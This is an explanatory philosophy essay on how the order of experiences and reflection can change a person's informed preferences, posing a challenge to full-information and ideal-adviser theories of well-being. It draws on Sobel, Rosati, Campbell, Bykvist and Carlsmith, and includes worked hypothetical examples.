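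The order of evidence shouldn't affect an ideal reasoner's final beliefs. Suppose a juror starts with even odds that a defendant is guilty. A fingerprint that is four times as likely if he is guilty raises the odds to 4 to 1. An independent alibi that is half as likely if he is guilty then lowers them to 2 to 1. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, so if she hears the alibi first, they fall to 1 to 2 and then rise to the same 2 to 1. But there is no such rule for how much a year of living alone should change what a person wants.

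### Two lives in two orders

The sequence objection to Brandt's definition takes four steps:

1. What is good for someone is what she would desire after vividly picturing every relevant fact.
2. She can't picture all the facts at once, so she takes them in some order.
3. How much a fact changes her desires can depend on what she has already pictured.
4. The same facts may therefore leave her with different desires, and the definition doesn't say which order to use.

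Step 3 is the most open to question. Brandt's patient goes over the facts repeatedly, which might gradually remove any extra influence the first fact had. But in Ariely and colleagues' noise experiments, the effect of a first anchor showed no sign of fading over nine trials. This evidence is only suggestive, because the students were naming prices, not reflecting on their lives.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. The forum post *Against utilitarianism*, by the writer Gwern, reconstructs the argument, and Campbell discusses its central distinction. In outline, it runs:

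1. To judge which life is best for a person, her informed self must know what each life is like.
2. She can learn some of this only by living the lives.
3. She must therefore live them one after another, and either remember the earlier ones or forget them.
4. If she remembers them, she doesn't experience the later lives as the actual person would.
5. If she forgets them, she judges from several standpoints, which may disagree.
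6. Either way, she has no single judgment that settles what is good for the actual person.

Suppose Nadia is choosing between life in a crowded family house and life alone as a composer. Her informed self lives both lives in full, one after the other, and remembers the first during the second. She rates each life out of ten while living it. The ratings are invented for illustration.

| | Family life | Solitary life |
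|---|---|---|
| Family life first | 8 | 5 |
| Solitary life first | 4 | 7 |

An informed version of Nadia, who has tried both living with a family and living alone, recommends whichever life she tried first. If she starts with the family, she gets used to people needing her, and solitude then feels empty. If she starts alone, she gets used to silence, and the family then feels like a long interruption. Both informed Nadias have lived the same two lives, so the actual Nadia can't choose between them by asking which has tried more.

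A defender of the theory could say that neither Nadia is fully informed. The Nadia who had a family first never learned how solitude feels to someone who has known nothing else. To be fully informed, she would have to experience each life without having lived the other first.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that no one could be the fully informed adviser the theory requires. Norlin (1995) sets out Rosati's reasoning in a review of the paper. An adviser who compares two very different lives must fully appreciate both. But appreciating a life of sympathetic attention to others takes a different sort of person from appreciating a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could be either sort would have no personality of her own, and so no basis for preferring one life to the other. Choosing an ice cream is different, because eating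 licorice doesn't change whether someone would have liked peach.

Rosati also doubts that people have reason to follow such an adviser. A man without empathy may not care what an empathetic version of himself wants for him, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of himself craves it.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the ideal adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also suggests a more modest theory, in which the adviser knows only what the person herself is capable of knowing. This would make the adviser less alien, but it wouldn't remove the effect of order. Nadia is capable of spending a month in each household, and she could still prefer whichever she tried first.

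Order is a more serious problem for the ideal-adviser theory than some other objections, because it affects which life the theory counts as better. The possibility that the informed self has a weak will, for example, doesn't refute the theory. Sobel points out in a review for BEARS, an online philosophy review service, that the theory has to explain what makes the actual person's life go better or worse, not construct someone who chooses perfectly.

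### Forgetting each life before the next

Campbell defends a version of the theory in which the informed person enters each life with no memory of having been anyone else, and afterwards recalls that life vividly, like a dream. He notes that if she kept her memories and lived through 1963 in every life, the news of President Kennedy's assassination would have its real effect only the first time.

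She then compares the lives in pairs. A life gets two points for a win, one if she can't tell the pair apart, and none for a loss. If X feels about as good as Y, and Y about as good as Z, but X feels clearly better than Z, then X gets three points, Y two and Z one.

For Nadia, forgetting leaves only the two ratings she gave when each life came first, 8 for the family and 7 for solitude, so order no longer makes a difference. But she gives the 8 after learning to prize company and the 7 after learning to prize silence. Campbell can compare the ratings because he asks only which life felt better from the inside and assumes all experiences fall on a single scale of satisfaction.

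His solution therefore doesn't tell us what is good for Nadia overall. Campbell accepts that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and that her idealized self might not want it for her. Under a full-information theory, what is good for Nadia depends on what she would want once informed, and that depends on whose standards she has when she wakes. If she has the standards she held before trying either life, the answer is determined by her upbringing, which also gave her experiences in a particular order. Campbell says he knows of no adequate solution to "the problem of too many voices" if there is no fact about how satisfying each life is.

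*Against utilitarianism* summarises a 2006 thesis in which Anton Tupa claims that the informed self could judge a life accurately from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it, and so would have nothing to forget. However, L. A. Paul argues in *Becoming a Vampire* that many of life's big decisions involve experiences that teach us things we can't learn otherwise. Even an informed self who relied on descriptions would have to read them in some order.

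### Choosing among the orders

The theory could instead count one life as better for Nadia only if her informed self would prefer it in every order. It would then not rank the family against solitude, but it might still rank both above ten years in prison. Bernheim and Rangel's rule treats actual choices in much the same way.

Ten experiences have 3,628,800 possible orders, and one strange order is enough to block a ranking on which all the others agree. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Nadia might see her relatives only as a burden if she read it before living with the family, but just laugh at it if she read it afterwards. An order that begins with the novel can therefore block a ranking unless the theory excludes that order as brainwashing, which requires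 an account of what brainwashing is.

Going with the preference that most orders produce would remove the veto, but the result would depend on how we count experiences. If we count one family life and one solitary life, half the possible orders begin with family life. If we split family life into childhood and parenthood, and allow the three experiences in any order, two thirds of the orders begin with a part of family life.

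Another option is to favor one order or standpoint. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers someone who would prefer to be single if she married, and married if she stayed single. He gives priority to how a person feels about a life while leading it. Suppose that as a wife she would rate marriage 4 and single life 6, while as a single woman she would rate single life 7 and marriage 9. The ratings that count are those she would give each life while leading it, which are 4 for marriage and 7 for single life. On this view single life is better for her, even though she would then wish she had married.

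This comparison needs a common scale for two possible versions of one woman. Rosati cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who defends the old view that such comparisons raise the same problem as comparisons between different people.

Giving priority to the judgment of the person who leads a life also favours lives that make people pleased with them. Carlsmith describes a machine that produces bliss, an example he credits to Carl Shulman. People who spend time in it come to see that time as the highest good. They may have discovered something, or they may have become addicted. One possible test is to distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its content, such as an orator who could convince you of anything. But Carlsmith notes that people become attached to their home town in a similar way, since they would have loved a different one if they had grown up there.

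### Accepting that some lives have no ranking

Defenders of the theory concede least by replying that some questions about a person's good have no answer. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* compares such questions to borderline cases of baldness, which a good definition should leave undecided. If some well-informed versions of him would recommend one life and some another, he accepts that the two lives are incomparable.

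Order effects needn't undermine every comparison. Another commenter observes that a day with a good book is better than a day of being beaten up by angry baboons, and an informed person would presumably prefer the book whatever the order. The theory could also still imply that drinking a glass of petrol is bad for someone who mistakes it for gin.

The drawback is that the theory may not answer the questions people most want it to answer. Choosing a career or deciding whether to have children is likely to change what someone wants, so these are also the choices where different orders are most likely to lead to different preferences. Nobody knows how often they would, because nobody has lived two complete lives in both orders. Still, it is not a serious problem if a theory implies that Nadia could live well either way.

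### Reflective equilibrium

In *reflective equilibrium*, a method made famous by John Rawls, people adjust their general principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as a formal version of standard practice in moral and political philosophy. With this method, too, the result may depend on where a person starts.

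One of Carlsmith's examples, a man called Giovanni, has three beliefs:

- It is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit.
- It is acceptable to buy a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Any two of these three beliefs are consistent, but all three together are not. Suppose Giovanni considers them one at a time and accepts each unless it contradicts what he has already accepted. He will always reject the last one. Each belief comes last in two of the six possible orders, so he can end up with three different sets of beliefs, each internally consistent. If he kept only the beliefs he accepts in every order, he would keep none.

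Real reflection is less mechanical, because Giovanni can go back and revise. Carlsmith supposes that he would give up the third belief if he had to choose. If Giovanni is much surer of the other two, he should give it up whatever order he considers the three in. Order matters most when he is about equally confident of all three, or when his confidence depends on order, as ethicists' ratings of trolley cases did. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, he would also consult background theories, for instance about what makes a difference morally relevant. These might break the tie, but the order in which he considers them could matter too.

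*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* models a whole community using the method of reflective equilibrium. Every agent is sure to reach an equilibrium, yet the community has surprising difficulty converging on a small number of them. A model can show only that the method doesn't guarantee agreement. How far real people would diverge depends on whether they revise their beliefs the way the agents do.

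### Errors or constructions

A *realist* about value thinks that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitude to them. If Giovanni accepts a belief in one order and rejects it in another, a realist can say that one of the results is false and that order misled him. If Nadia's changing desires were evidence of an independent value, there would be a correct amount for each experience to change them. The order of her experiences would then make no difference to the result, as with the juror.

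David Enoch argued in 2005, in a passage quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, that the natural reason for idealizing people's responses assumes that those responses track something independent of them. Similarly, we keep a watch's battery charged because we want the watch to match the real time. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and the battery wouldn't matter.

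Realism explains what has gone wrong, but Giovanni can't work out from it which of his conclusions is false. It is also harder to believe about personal choices like Nadia's. Kirwin suggests that realism seems silly there because we think it perfectly acceptable for people to value different things. If one person likes vanilla ice cream and another likes peanut-butter-cup, neither seems to have made a mistake.

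A *constructivist* thinks that the right procedure makes things valuable, so she can't dismiss a result as an error without saying which procedures count. She can partly answer Enoch with another of Carlsmith's examples, in which Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a robot without consciousness. Learning this corrects Alfred by his own standards, without appeal to any independent value. But Carlsmith points out that this kind of mistake straightforwardly explains only one of his eight examples. In another, Giovanni has to decide which of his own convictions to give up.

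A machine whose goal of maximizing paperclips was stored in one fixed place would not face this problem. New information could change its plans but not its goal, whatever order the information came in. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such place, and that their values are too entangled with their beliefs and habits for anyone to identify those values directly.

Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the right procedure and finds problems with all of them. The first is to specify it without reference to the person's attitudes. Full information is the most attractive candidate, because someone who had it would have nothing left to learn from the world, but that person might be unrecognisable. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather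 have happy puppies, and can't tell whether this other version has seen something precious or gone wrong. If order matters, there could be several such versions of him, each with a different plan.

The second way is to use the person's actual attitudes, but Nadia may have no view about which order to trust, or her view may depend on which life she thought about first. The third is to use her idealized attitudes, but this is circular because she needs a procedure to find out what those are. An informed Nadia might well endorse whichever order she had followed, whether she started with life with the family or life alone.

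Carlsmith concludes that people can't keep trying forever to approximate the selves they would become under ideal conditions, and must actively create themselves. They can still correct mistakes about how to get what they value, and they can choose how much authority to give an imagined adviser. Nadia could listen to both informed selves and then make up her own mind. But she would have to give up hoping for an answer that was right for her regardless of what she decided, and if order influenced her decision, no neutral adviser could tell her.
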